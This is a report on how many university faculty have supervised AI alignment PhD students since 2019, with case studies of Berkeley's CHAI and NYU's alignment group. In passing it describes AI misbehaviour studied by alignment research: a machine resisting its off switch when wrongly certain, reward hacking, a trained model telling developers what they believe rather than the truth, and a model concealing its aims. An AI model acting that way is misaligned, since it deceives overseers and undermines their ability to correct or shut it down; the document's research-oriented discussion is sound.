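# University Faculty Who Supervise AI Alignment PhD Students: Growth Since 2019

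## What a doctoral adviser does, and how few worked on alignment in 2019

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence systems pursue what their designers and users intend. It is part of AI safety, the wider field of preventing harm from AI systems. Doctoral programs train many alignment researchers, and every doctoral student needs an adviser, a professor who takes formal responsibility for the student's research and thesis. In 2019 few professors would supervise a thesis on alignment. More did so in the following years, at UC Berkeley, New York University, Cambridge, MIT and other universities. Some were new hires, and some were established researchers who had changed subject.

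At the start of this period, the literature had no single accepted definition of "alignment", as Carroll (2018) found in *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches*. Carroll quoted a simple definition from the researcher Paul Christiano, that a system is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. Burden and colleagues (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, instead define an aligned system as one that behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which might be one person, an institution or all of humanity.

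The looseness affects any count of advisers. A professor who studies how a robot can learn its user's preferences works on alignment under either definition. But few people would call a professor an alignment researcher for studying why tiny changes to a picture fool an image classifier, even though that is AI safety work and the professor might happily take a student with an alignment thesis. So it helps to keep two counts. The narrow count covers alignment-focused faculty, who can act as main adviser and have alignment as a central research subject. The broad count adds safety-adjacent faculty, who work on neighbouring subjects such as robustness, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) or privacy and would accept an alignment thesis.

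### What only a professor can supply

A computer science PhD in the United States typically takes about six years, according to *Getting a Computer Science PhD in the USA*, a guide by a professor who has read thousands of applications. The student passes courses and exams, does original research, writes it up as a dissertation and defends it before a committee. In *Thoughts on PhD Applications*, a talk for applicants, Kothari says that the one-to-one relationship with the adviser is central to the degree and that, with some qualification, the classes students take do not matter.

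Advisers often help decide who is admitted to a PhD. The graduate school formally admits students, but professors in the department read the applications, and very often individual professors or research groups decide on the applicants in their own area. The dependence on faculty is more explicit in Britain, where applicants normally contact a faculty member and work out a topic before applying, as *Careers in Beneficial AI Research* (Gleave, 2020) explains. In either system, better grades will not help a strong applicant whose subject interests nobody in the department.

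Advisers also help fund their students. American departments pay doctoral students through fellowships, teaching work and research assistantships, and the assistantships usually depend on a professor's grant. *Getting a Computer Science PhD in the USA* puts the cost of one student at roughly $300,000 over about five years, only part of which reaches the student, and reminds applicants that they are asking a professor to raise that money.

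At the end of the degree, a small thesis committee, mostly professors, reads the dissertation and decides whether it passes, and the university then awards the degree. A researcher at a nonprofit or a company can suggest the problem, meet the student every week and co-write the papers, and may sit on the committee. But that researcher ordinarily cannot be the adviser of record without a university appointment.

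An applicant's letters of reference need not all come from professors, and a detailed letter from a manager in industry can help more than a perfunctory one from a lecturer. But admissions readers trust writers whose standards they know, and people outside universities often do not know how to write for them. Gleave, then a doctoral candidate at Berkeley, saw this at AI Safety Camp, which forms teams to work on a safety project under a mentor. The project ideas were often good, but the mentors were often badly placed to write recommendation letters. This hurts participants who want to apply for a PhD, since letters count for more than anything except publications.

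A tenure-track post is a professorship that begins with a fixed probation, commonly about six years in the United States, after which the university either grants a permanent position (tenure) or lets the person go. Tenure-track professors can normally advise doctoral students from the start, but they also have to build a publication record quickly, which discourages work on subjects that are hard to publish. A professor on leave keeps the university post while working somewhere else, usually has less time for existing students, and often takes no new ones. The department's web page may still list that professor as faculty.

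Co-supervision means that two or more professors share a student. Rohin Shah, a well-known alignment researcher, did a PhD at Berkeley with Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, according to the Future of Life Institute's *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 1)*. Adding up those three professors' student lists would count Shah three times.

### The starting point in 2019

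Alignment research had developed mostly outside academic departments. Burden and colleagues identify the early institutions as the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 and that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005. Neither met the need for PhD advisers. MIRI is not a university, and although the Oxford institute belonged to one, Gleave warned applicants that it could not directly take students.

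The exception was the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which opened in 2016 with headquarters at Berkeley and branches at Michigan and Cornell. Russell (2020), in *CHAI 2020 Progress Report*, counted nine faculty investigators, 18 affiliated faculty and roughly 25 doctoral students that September. Those figures come a year late for a 2019 baseline, and the centre was growing, so the 2019 numbers were probably a little lower. The sums involved could be small. In November 2019 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy recommended $200,000 over two years for the centre's graduate students and postdocs, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* (2019). At $60,000 a student per year, that pays for fewer than two students at a time. (It was a supplement to a grant from 2016, so it is no measure of the whole budget.)

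Outside Berkeley, Gleave recommended Dorsa Sadigh and Chelsea Finn at Stanford, and Roger Grosse and David Duvenaud at Toronto, as advisers for machine learning work with some connection to beneficial AI. The guide is dated July 2020, and Gleave edited it afterwards, but all four already had their posts in 2019. Counting them as alignment advisers uses a broad definition. The number of faculty outside Berkeley who would have called alignment a central subject of their research in 2019 may have been close to zero.

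Gleave also advised applicants to choose the strongest program and give less weight to whether they could work there on the topics they thought important. Gleave thought most advisers would let a student spend part of their time on safety, especially late in the degree, and that a student with no interested professor nearby could often collaborate with people at other universities. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, for example, advised graduate students at other schools remotely while still a student at Berkeley. Students without an alignment adviser could therefore sometimes still work in the field, but alignment often became a side project alongside a thesis on something else.

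The research literature of the time gives a similar picture. In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) tried to measure the field by counting publications. They searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for work from 1985 to 2019 in areas that included AI ethics, AI policy, adversarial robustness, interpretability, fairness, safe exploration, reward hacking and value alignment. They adjusted each query on Scopus until about 90% of a sample of the results was relevant, then ran the same queries on the other two databases. They retrieved their data on January 26, 2020.

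Juric and colleagues' main finding is that research activity has increased significantly since 2015, mostly in interpretability. Value alignment was a low-volume topic, as were reward hacking (a system earning its reward in a way its designers did not want) and interruptibility (whether people can safely switch a system off). They nevertheless named value alignment the most important subject in the long term, and described it as growing suddenly "from relative obscurity".

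The direction of the trend is believable, but the totals should be read with care. The query for interpretability requires only "interpretable" or "interpretability" together with "artificial intelligence", so it includes a great deal of ordinary machine learning. *Expert Systems with Applications* has the most technical safety papers of any journal in the data, with 249, and "fuzzy systems" appears as a keyword 929 times, though few alignment researchers would recognise that as their field. The query for value alignment requires the word "ethics", so it would miss a purely technical paper that never used it. The study lists over- and underestimation from the queries among its limitations. It also notes that much of the interesting work appeared only as preprints or blog posts, while MIRI had decided to keep most of its results private.

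Universities hire and promote professors largely on peer-reviewed publications. When a subject's ideas circulate on blogs, few of its researchers build the record needed to win a tenure-track post and advise PhD students, however good their ideas are.

### Two kinds of shortage

One explanation for the scarcity is that few professors considered alignment a proper thesis subject. Russell listed "legitimacy building" among the Berkeley centre's goals and wrote of wanting to move its ideas out of a small and cloistered safety community into mainstream AI. In the same document, he described Hadfield-Menell, whom MIT had hired to start in 2021, as the first person, as far as the centre knew, to win a faculty job at a major university with a job talk focused on misalignment. If that is right, nobody before 2020 had got such a job by presenting alignment as their main work, and the professors who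 cared about it had been hired for something else.

The survey data show little outright hostility to AI safety, however. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) surveyed 524 researchers who had published at one of two leading machine learning conferences. In September and October 2019, when the survey ran, only 3% had never heard of AI safety, and 68% thought the field should give it more priority. In a similar 2016 survey, 47% thought so, but that survey defined safety differently, so the size of the rise is uncertain.

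These answers show less support for alignment than they seem to. Zhang and colleagues defined safety broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following their operators' intentions, and an engineer would have little reason to object to that. Only 15% called themselves "very familiar" with the topic, the answer meant for people who had worked on it. Asked about specific issues for the coming decade, the researchers rated value alignment significantly less important than the American public did. The response rate was also low, at 17%. By 2019, most machine learning researchers probably supported safety work but worked on something else. Their support did not qualify them to supervise a thesis on alignment, because an adviser has to know the subject well enough to judge which problems are worth three or more years.

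The other explanation is that universities were short of AI professors of every kind. *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (Gil and Selman, 2019), a national research plan released in August 2019 by two American computing organisations, reported that all US universities were looking for AI faculty and "struggling to hire", above all at senior levels and in areas that industry wanted. Students were crowding into AI courses and research groups, while many professors were leaving for companies or splitting their time between a university and a corporate lab. Companies offered higher salaries, more data and computing power, and more colleagues. Gil and Selman saw trouble both in recruiting junior faculty and in keeping tenured senior faculty. Their proposed remedies included multi-year fellowships and starting grants for young faculty, and a set of national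 centres, each with about 100 professors, 500 students and $100 million a year. They also wanted incentives for students to enter new interdisciplinary areas, such as "AI safety engineering".

Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin tried to measure the departures of AI professors to industry between 2004 and 2018, using LinkedIn profiles and the affiliations on published papers. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reports that companies were offering professors at North American universities pay that the universities could not match. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), the departures affected doctoral students more than undergraduates, but Gofman and Jin studied the students' success in founding startups, so their result is only indirect evidence about supervision.

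Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) later disputed the idea that departures to industry explain the shortage. They concluded that AI experts still wanted academic careers, but university hiring had not kept up with student demand, Inside Higher Ed reported. If they are right, universities could close the gap by creating more posts, if they had the budget. However, CSET was writing about teaching capacity, which can grow without adding thesis advisers, as when a lecturer takes over a large introductory course. It also warned that policies for teaching and for research can work against each other.

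The two explanations have different implications for alignment. If companies were hiring professors away, they would be likely to recruit new alignment advisers too, since the companies building the largest models also employ alignment researchers. If instead universities had too few posts, an alignment specialist had to compete for one with candidates from every other branch of AI, and it would be easier to gain an adviser by having an established professor turn to alignment. Both explanations could be true, but under either one, the first obstacle was still that few people did alignment research themselves.

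The number of professors who began supervising alignment students after 2019 doesn't show how many doctoral places they created, because an adviser's intake, the number of new doctoral students taken in a year, may be one or two in some years and zero during a leave. Measuring the growth also requires knowing how much those places reduced the supervision gap, the difference between the number of qualified people looking for an alignment adviser and the number of places open to them, and whether researchers returned from nonprofits and companies to faculty posts or kept moving in the other direction.

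## Berkeley: an existing centre gains new advisers

In August 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years for Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). Three other Berkeley professors joined him: Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, who work on robotics and machine learning, and the psychologist Tom Griffiths. The other members were two computer scientists at Cornell and two at Michigan.

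Open Philanthropy wanted to build the field of AI safety. It expected a centre to make it easier for researchers to learn about the subject and perhaps move into it, and it hoped that a well-funded group at a major university would establish the subject within machine learning. It was also backing Russell personally. It knew of no other mainstream academic of his seniority who was as focused on the risks of advanced AI, a sign of how few senior advisers there were.

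The grant was large for the subject but small for a research centre. It averaged $1.1 million a year, while Russell estimated that CHAI could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. At roughly $60,000 each, the 25 or so doctoral students of 2020 would have cost about $1.5 million a year, so the grant couldn't have covered them all. Teaching work, fellowships and the professors' other grants presumably made up the difference. In January 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended a renewal of $11,955,246 over five years, partly to expand student training, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*. That is about $2.4 million a year, more than twice the original rate.

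CHAI was founded on the idea that a machine should help people get what they want, while staying uncertain what that is and treating their behaviour as evidence of it, instead of pursuing a fixed objective. A thesis on the questions this raises is an alignment thesis under any definition. One early CHAI paper applies the idea to the off switch. If a machine is unsure whether its plan is good for someone, it has a reason to let that person switch it off, because the person probably knows better. The argument fails if the machine starts from bad assumptions and becomes wrongly certain of what people want, because it then can't learn anything from their decision. Russell acknowledged this in 2020 and called the result a partial solution.

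### How a student joins

Doctoral students apply to a Berkeley graduate program, since CHAI does not admit them itself. They may mention CHAI in their applications, but the centre cannot review or comment on these, according to CHAI's *Work With Us*. It will discuss supervision once the university has admitted someone. Most of the centre's Berkeley faculty are in the department of electrical engineering and computer sciences (EECS), but students have also come through other programs. Vael Gates earned a doctorate in neuroscience, and Thomas Krendl Gilbert in machine ethics and epistemology.

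CHAI's professors still have a say in admissions. The centre is part of a much larger group, the Berkeley AI Research Lab, and several CHAI faculty were on that lab's admissions committee in 2020. Russell reported that the committee was seeing more and more applicants who named the centre. Even so, applicants compete with everyone else who wants to study AI at Berkeley, and settle on a thesis supervisor only after they are admitted. This probably favours people with strong machine learning records over people whose main qualification is having thought hard about alignment.

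An internship at CHAI can help applicants. At least four of the 20 doctoral students CHAI currently lists were interns there. One of them, Erik Jenner, interned with Gleave, who was then a student, and started a PhD under Russell in 2022. CHAI's doctoral students choose and mentor many of the interns, so the centre can get to know possible applicants without using much of a professor's time.

Once admitted, students get advice from CHAI's faculty, its research scientist Andrew Critch and each other. CHAI holds two weekly seminars, one technical and one interdisciplinary, and Berkeley has offered graduate courses on the subject since 2016. Students rated informal exchanges more highly than any of this, especially mentoring one another and arguing with people in the wider lab. A lone alignment adviser in another department would struggle to offer such exchanges.

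### More money, but not more students

A record six new doctoral students joined CHAI in fall 2020 to study with Russell and Dragan. Russell (2022) counted eight new graduate students between July 2020 and December 2021 in *CHAI Progress Report*. For the year from May 2022, Russell (2023) counted two in *Progress Report*. Four is the better figure for that year, because CHAI (2022) announced four new students by name in August 2022 and all four are on the centre's current list.

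That list, in CHAI's *Our People*, gives each student's starting year. Two of the 20 students started in 2019, five in 2020, three in 2021, four in 2022, two in 2023, three in 2024 and one in 2025. The early figures are too low because the list leaves out students who have finished, such as Olivia Watkins, who started in 2019 and left for OpenAI in 2024. The true decline may be steeper than it looks. But CHAI updates the list slowly, and it still describes as an undergraduate one student who started in 2023, so it may well be missing some recent arrivals.

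With those caveats, CHAI seems to have taken on four to six students a year in its better years and fewer since 2023. Its total number of students has gone from about 25 to about 20, even though the main grant more than doubled. The two totals may not cover the same people, since the earlier one may include students at Cornell and Michigan, but there is no sign that the extra money led to growth.

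The most likely reason is a shortage of advisers. CHAI names an adviser for 13 of the 20 students. Russell advises 12 of those 13, five of them jointly with another professor. Five of the centre's seven research fellows, who already have doctorates, also work with him. Extra money can pay for more fellows, who can help advise junior researchers, and CHAI added three postdocs in the year to April 2023. But money does not give Russell more time, and each student still needs a professor as adviser of record.

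Not every CHAI student works on alignment. About a dozen of the 20 describe their work in terms of safety, alignment, human preferences or cooperation between people and machines. Others study the theory of reinforcement learning (training a system by reward) or how a system can build a usable model of the world. The 25 students in 2020 were probably a similar mix, so that number belongs in the broad count.

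### What the graduates did

Russell counted six PhDs completed between July 2020 and December 2021. The correct number is five, because one of the six, Karthika Mohan, had been a postdoc, according to CHAI's (2021) announcement of Mohan's move to Oregon State University. The table combines those five with later graduates for whom CHAI or Russell gives a finishing date.

| Graduate | Finished | Thesis title or main subject | Went to |
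|---|---|---|---|
| Rohin Shah | 2020 | *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World* | DeepMind |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | 2021 (thesis) | *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* | Professor, MIT |
| Thanard Kurutach | 2021 | *Learning, Planning, and Acting with Models* | Cruise (self-driving cars) |
| Thomas Krendl Gilbert | 2021 | Machine ethics | Postdoc, Cornell Tech |
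| Vael Gates | 2021 | Computational cognitive science | Postdoc, Stanford |
| Smitha Milli | 2022 | Objectives for systems that interact with people | Postdoc, then Meta |
| Dan Hendrycks | 2022 | Robustness; measuring models' grasp of human values | Center for AI Safety |
| Adam Gleave | 2023 | Specifying rewards | FAR AI, as founder |
| Michael Dennis | 2023 | Automatic design of training environments | DeepMind |
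| Paria Rashidinejad | 2022–23 | Reinforcement learning theory | Postdoc, Berkeley |
| Andrea Bajcsy | 2022–23 | Robots that learn from people's corrections | Professor, Carnegie Mellon |
| Sam Toyer | 2024 | Agents that infer people's preferences | OpenAI |
| Olivia Watkins | 2024 | Learning with human supervision | OpenAI |

Only two of the 13 became professors, though some of the postdocs may follow. CHAI has trained a fair number of alignment researchers, but few of them can supervise PhD students yet.

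Shah started a doctorate at Berkeley in 2014, two years before CHAI existed, to work with Ras Bodik on program synthesis (getting a computer to write a program from a description of what it should do). In the fourth year, Shah became convinced that building safe, aligned AI was important, and moved to CHAI in fall 2017.

The thesis grew out of a 2019 paper that Shah wrote with Dragan, Abbeel and two junior collaborators. Researchers had usually tried to learn what people want by watching what they do. The paper starts from the fact that people have already acted on the world before the robot arrives, so the world's present state contains evidence about their preferences. Suppose a robot enters a busy room and finds a fragile vase unbroken in the middle of the floor. People must have been walking around it, so they probably care about it, and the robot can work this out without seeing anyone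 take a step. The same reasoning explains why doing nothing is usually fairly safe, since people have already arranged things more or less as they like them.

Shah finished the PhD in 2020, after six years, and joined DeepMind's safety team as a research scientist. While a student, Shah mentored interns and started the *Alignment Newsletter*, which by 2020 had about 1,700 subscribers and summaries of almost 1,500 papers.

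Shah entered Berkeley to study another subject and was able to switch to alignment because three professors there were willing to supervise it. Gleave's advice to choose the strongest program and worry less about its topics works much better at a university where such a switch is possible. Admissions figures also understate what an alignment adviser contributes, because some students switch to alignment after they have enrolled.

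### Steinhardt and a second group

Jacob Steinhardt is the clearest case of a new alignment adviser at Berkeley from outside CHAI. Steinhardt did graduate work in artificial intelligence at Stanford, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Jacob Steinhardt*, and worked for OpenAI and Open Philanthropy, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community*. Steinhardt had worked for an advanced AI developer and the main funder of university alignment research before advising students at Berkeley. By September 2020, Steinhardt was at Berkeley and had spoken at CHAI's technical seminar.

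Steinhardt was appointed in statistics and now also holds a post in EECS, so applicants can apply to either department. Statistics may suit someone with a mathematical background who would not stand out among computer science applicants.

Steinhardt's research belongs in the narrow count. Its stated aim is to make machine learning systems reliable and aligned with human values, and it includes work on reward hacking and on how to oversee systems too large for any one person to understand. In 2023 the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences named Steinhardt an early-career fellow under the heading "Alignment", for a project to build AI systems that help people understand other AI systems. CHAI lists Steinhardt as an affiliate, a looser connection than its own faculty have.

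Dan Hendrycks's doctorate shows how much supervision could come from professors less central to CHAI. Hendrycks was a doctoral student from 2018 to 2022 and is listed among the centre's alumni. Russell's 2022 list of publications includes four papers with Hendrycks as first author. Steinhardt and Dawn Song, a computer security specialist and CHAI affiliate, co-authored all four. Russell, Abbeel and Dragan are not co-authors on any of them. Steinhardt and Song were very probably the advisers, though co-authorship alone does not prove it.

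Two of the four papers are about image classifiers that fail on pictures unlike their training data. Another introduced a test of how well language models answer questions across a wide range of subjects. Only the fourth, *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, is explicitly about alignment. Someone who sorted theses by title might have put Hendrycks under robustness, yet Hendrycks now directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. This case is the best argument for keeping the broad count as well as the narrow one, because it shows that a security professor who would never claim to be an alignment researcher can still help to train one.

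Hendrycks also supervised interns while still a student, including one who studied power-seeking by AI agents and another who studied how much language models know about morality. Gleave, Shah and several others supervised interns as students too. A count of only professors and their doctoral students leaves out this work, although none of it could lead to a degree.

### Who is left to take students

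Steinhardt is also co-founder and chief executive of Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. The Hertz Foundation lists this role alongside the professorship, so Steinhardt has kept the faculty post and can still advise students. But running an organisation takes time away from running a research group, so Steinhardt will probably take fewer new students than before. Some of them might benefit from the connection to Transluce, since a lab can offer engineers and computing power that a statistics department lacks. For someone applying now, whether Steinhardt plans to take students this year matters more than the faculty post.

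CHAI's own faculty list needs similar care. It has ten names, but three of them work at Cornell or Michigan, and two psychologists, Griffiths and Tania Lombrozo, have moved from Berkeley to Princeton. That leaves five who could be the main adviser of a Berkeley student: Russell, Abbeel, Dragan, Emma Pierson and Serina Chang. Only one student on the current list names Dragan as an adviser, jointly with Russell, and that student started in 2020. (Dragan runs a separate lab on interaction between people and robots, and its students need not appear on CHAI's list.)

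Universities compete for affiliates as well. Three of the eight affiliates CHAI added between mid-2020 and the end of 2021 were computer scientists at Berkeley: Moritz Hardt, Rediet Abebe and Nika Haghtalab. Hardt and Abebe, who now hold posts in Germany, were not alignment specialists, but both worked on the social effects of algorithms and might have taken a student whose thesis touched on alignment. Haghtalab is still at Berkeley, where she and Russell now co-advise a doctoral student who works on AI safety and economics.

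Pierson and Chang are the two of CHAI's five possible Berkeley advisers who joined after its founding. Pierson uses machine learning to study health and inequality, and Chang works where AI meets public health and social science. In April 2026, the University of Washington's electrical and computer engineering department posted an advertisement for Pierson's lab (UW ECE, 2026). The lab wanted people with experience in language models or interpretability and an interest in health, social science or "safe/reliable ML". The first project described uses sparse autoencoders, a tool for separating out the concepts inside a neural network, to generate scientific hypotheses. Alignment researchers use the same tool to look for signs of what a model is doing, so a student in the lab could learn a lot that applies to alignment. But the lab's own questions are about health and society, so Pierson belongs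 in the broad count. Chang also belongs in the broad count at most.

The narrow count for Berkeley includes Russell, Steinhardt and probably Dragan, whose work on how robots can infer people's goals is close to the centre's founding idea. Abbeel lists AI safety as one interest among many. Russell and Dragan were both there in 2016, so Berkeley's net gain in alignment-focused advisers is one person, Steinhardt, who now also has a second job.

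Another possible addition is Sayash Kapoor, co-author of the book *AI Snake Oil*, who is due to join Berkeley's School of Information in 2027 and has been recruiting students to work on evaluating frontier AI (the most capable current models). Whether this counts as alignment supervision depends on what the students evaluate. A thesis on how to detect that a model is concealing its aims would clearly qualify, but one on whether coding tests predict how useful a model is at work would not, even if its methods later helped someone detect concealment. Until there are theses to look at, it is safer to put Kapoor in the broad count. At the usual pace of an American PhD, students who start in 2027 will finish around 2033.

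## NYU: an established language researcher turns to alignment, then goes on leave

New York University gained an alignment adviser when one of its existing professors turned to the subject, whereas Berkeley hired Jacob Steinhardt. In 2022 Sam Bowman, known for testing how well computers understand language, started a group to work on alignment. That summer he went on leave to work at the AI company Anthropic, and he has not returned.

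### From language tests to alignment

Bowman finished his PhD at Stanford in 2016 and immediately joined the NYU faculty. Potts (2023), in *Podcast episode*, interviewed him about his work before and after the move. As a student, Bowman had built a collection of about 500,000 sentence pairs for training and testing programs on whether one sentence implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. He later helped create GLUE, which scores a system on nine language tasks. When Google researchers introduced BERT in 2018, they reported results on only eight of the tasks because they considered the ninth impossible. Better-trained versions of similar systems soon made progress on the ninth too, and progress on SuperGLUE, a harder replacement, was if anything faster.

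In October 2021, Bowman argued in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that language researchers often played down their field's successes, partly to counter hype, and so published false claims about what the best systems couldn't do. He thought this made them less credible on present harms, such as biased résumé screening, and left them unprepared for much larger effects later. Potts, one of his two former PhD advisers, was more worried about people trusting these systems too much. Bowman replied that he had written for other researchers, and agreed that the hype outside the field was real.

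The founding post on NYU's website explains how this led Bowman to alignment. Systems had come to match people on most of the tests that the field trusted in 2018 or 2019, and some of the most useful abilities of OpenAI's GPT-3 had appeared without anyone designing them. Bowman thought another decade at that pace could plausibly bring human-like behaviour in most language use, reasoning and planning. The risks he described require only that systems be competent enough, which he considered plausible, and too opaque for anyone to audit their reasoning reliably, which he considered the default.

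In one of his examples, developers train a model to be truthful by rewarding answers that people judge to be true. A model that knows little about its own situation will probably learn to try to tell the truth. A model that understands who is training it may instead learn to say whatever its developers believe. The two models would give the same answers wherever the developers are right, so the developers would have trouble telling from ordinary testing which one they had.

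Bowman estimated that a couple of hundred people were working on AI safety. He thought alignment was the obvious place for someone with his training to help, since many of its open problems looked like language research. Because he could keep his methods and apply them to a new question, moving him into alignment was much easier than training a new professor. The same should hold for other established researchers, at least those whose old field is this close to alignment.

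Bowman probably also had tenure by the time he announced the group, since his NYU page puts the latest news first and lists his tenure just below the group. But his interest came before tenure. In a statement for the Future of Life Institute's *Samuel Bowman*, written while he was still an assistant professor, he warned of catastrophic accidents and offered to co-advise students who cared about these risks. Tenure may have made it safer to put "alignment" in the group's name. Even in February 2023, Potts found the word baffling and told Bowman that his technical definition sounded like what everyone in AI does anyway.

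### The group and its members

Bowman's hiring notice, *NYU is hiring alignment-interested researchers!*, described plans for a center inspired by CHAI but focused on experiments with large language models. The first funder, Open Philanthropy, paid for a project inspired by debate, a proposed safety method in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a human judge who knows less than they do. Bowman warned applicants that he would mentor less closely the following year because he would be visiting Anthropic, and he asked for people who could work fairly independently.

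The NYU Alignment Research Group started with about a dozen researchers. Bowman described university labs as mostly names for groups of people within existing departments, and he meant this one as a public commitment to alignment research. The group added no professorships at NYU, and doctoral students still needed a place in data science, computer science or linguistics.

In April 2024, NYU Center for Data Science's *People* listed four doctoral students with Bowman as an adviser. He also supervised at least two postdocs, Shi Feng and Julian Michael. Bowman shared Feng with the NYU computer scientist He He, according to *PhD students*, a list on her website. Michael's work included debate, according to NYU Center for Data Science's *Julian Michael*. The dates and later job given here for Michael come from a weaker source, IQ.wiki's *Julian Michael*.

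| Name | Position | Supervised by | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Pfau | Doctoral student | Bowman and He He | Still a student, under He He |
| Angelica Chen | Doctoral student | Kyunghyun Cho and Bowman | Off the student list by October 2026 |
| Jason Phang | Doctoral student | Bowman, Cho and Krzysztof Geras | Off the student list by October 2026 |
| Nikita Nangia | Doctoral student | Bowman | Off the student list by October 2026 |
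| Shi Feng | Postdoc, until 2024 | He He and Bowman | Assistant professor, George Washington University |
| Julian Michael | Postdoc, 2022–24 | Bowman | Meta |

Of the four doctoral students, only Pfau had a biography that mentioned the group. He was studying how language models fail to generalise honestly, which is an alignment topic. The other three described broader interests in language and machine learning, and Phang also worked on medical imaging. When a professor changes subject, the students who came for the old one remain, so it can take years before new theses reflect the change. Counting all four as alignment students because of their adviser would overstate how many NYU had gained.

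### GPQA, a test for supervising experts

GPQA, a set of exam questions from 2023, shows how well Bowman's older skills suited the new subject. Its first author, David Rein, was a researcher in the group. Princeton's notice of a talk in February 2023 gave his topic as scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on work that people can't easily check.

The group planned to study this with experiments it called "sandwiching". Researchers give participants a task they cannot do alone and an unreliable AI tool that has some of the knowledge they lack, then see whether the participants can reach reliable answers. The questions must be too hard for the participants to answer alone, but experts must be able to answer them so that someone can mark the results.

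According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), GPQA has 448 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four possible answers. Specialists wrote them to be "Google-proof", so that searching the web would not help much. Other specialists, who held or were pursuing PhDs in the relevant subject, got 65% right, or 74% after discounting errors that they identified in retrospect. Highly skilled people from outside the subject got only 34% right, compared with 25% for guessing, although they could use the web without restriction and spent more than 30 minutes on average.

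An oversight experiment needs this gap between the two groups. But even by the corrected figure, specialists disagree with the official answer on about a quarter of the questions, and an experimenter can't mark people against answers that may be wrong. A smaller set, GPQA Diamond, reduces this problem by keeping only the 198 questions that both independent specialists got right and most of the outsiders got wrong.

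GPQA Diamond became a standard way to compare AI models. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA came out. By September 1, 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, at 95.45%, which works out to nine wrong answers. Two other companies' models were within a percentage point. Vals AI, an independent tester, has stopped running the test on new models. The scores can't be compared directly with the specialists' 65%, which covers the full set, because the Diamond questions are ones that specialists had already answered correctly.

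GPQA is therefore no longer useful for ranking models. Its questions are presumably as hard for people outside the field to check as they were in 2023, so they could still be used in oversight experiments. But a sandwiching experiment needs a model that is often wrong, so a researcher would now have to use an older model or write harder questions.

### A leave that kept getting longer

Bowman's leave began in summer 2022, so his group never had a full academic year with its founder working mainly at NYU. He seems at first to have expected to return soon, since in the February 2023 interview he talked about what he would do as his sabbatical ended. His NYU page later listed the leave as lasting "through at least 2025". In July 2026 NYU's *PhD Advisors* still listed him, with a note that he was on leave for 2025–2026. On his current homepage, Bowman calls it a long-term leave and says that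 he led the group during 2022–24. His biography in Foresight Institute's *Samuel Bowman* includes the phrase "When I was active at NYU".

In the founding post, Bowman expected the group to take another couple of doctoral students in the next round of applications. But he then used NYU's *Advising and Admissions* page to rule out new students, visitors and staff of his own for 2023–24 and 2024–25, and suggested that applicants contact others in the group. On his NYU page, he said he was still advising research there but accepting no new students. In October 2026, the NYU Center for Data Science's *PhD Students* page listed no one with Bowman as adviser. That list does not cover computer science or linguistics, so he could still have a student in either field, but he probably admitted nobody after 2022.

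Bowman's existing students seem to have fared better than the applicants. Three of the four already had a second adviser. The fourth, Nangia, had none listed and so depended most on Bowman's promise to keep advising from Anthropic. Nangia, Chen and Phang have presumably graduated. Pfau's biography still names both Bowman and He He as advisers, but the official entry on the same page now lists only He He. Pfau is also a research scientist at the UK government's AI Security Institute, according to *Jacob Pfau*, a page from MATS, which pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors.

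University announcements can make the group's leadership look unchanged. NYU Courant's *NYU Alignment Research Group Joins Microsoft’s External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA)* (2026), from July, names Bowman, He He and Mengye Ren as its leaders. It also calls He He an assistant professor, although NYU's list of advisers that month listed her as an associate professor, so it may be based on an old description. The announcement marked a $25,000 gift from Microsoft, which would support one doctoral student for five months at $60,000 a year.

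### Who can supervise an alignment thesis now

He He is the clearest case at NYU, and she too seems to have shifted her research. In an earlier statement for the Future of Life Institute's *He He*, she described work on language systems that don't state falsehoods and on avoiding catastrophic failures in unfamiliar situations, which would have put her in the broad count. MATS's *He He* now lists her focus as monitoring, tests for dangerous capabilities, scalable oversight and safeguards. With Pfau as her student and Feng as a former postdoc, she belongs in the narrow count.

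She is listed as the adviser of four data science students. She shares three of them with other professors, and those three may not be working on alignment. If Bowman's presence helped draw her towards the subject, his most lasting contribution to supervision at NYU may be a colleague who can supervise alignment students. The evidence shows only that they worked closely together while her interests shifted.

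Ren, an assistant professor of computer science, advises two data science students, one jointly with Yann LeCun. Ren leads an alignment group and could be considered for the narrow count, but the broad count is safer without clearer evidence that alignment is central to Ren's research. Cho has co-advised two of Bowman's students, and Eunsol Choi co-advises one student with He He. Both work on language and machine learning and might be useful second advisers for an alignment thesis, but co-advising someone else's student is weak evidence that they would be the main adviser for one.

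NYU has also hired Gautam Kamath, who was due to start as an assistant professor in September 2026. According to NYU Courant's *Welcome Courant's Newest Faculty Members (AY 2026-27)* (2026), he works on trustworthy algorithms, statistics and machine learning, especially privacy and robustness. The announcement covers 13 new faculty, and none of their biographies mentions alignment.

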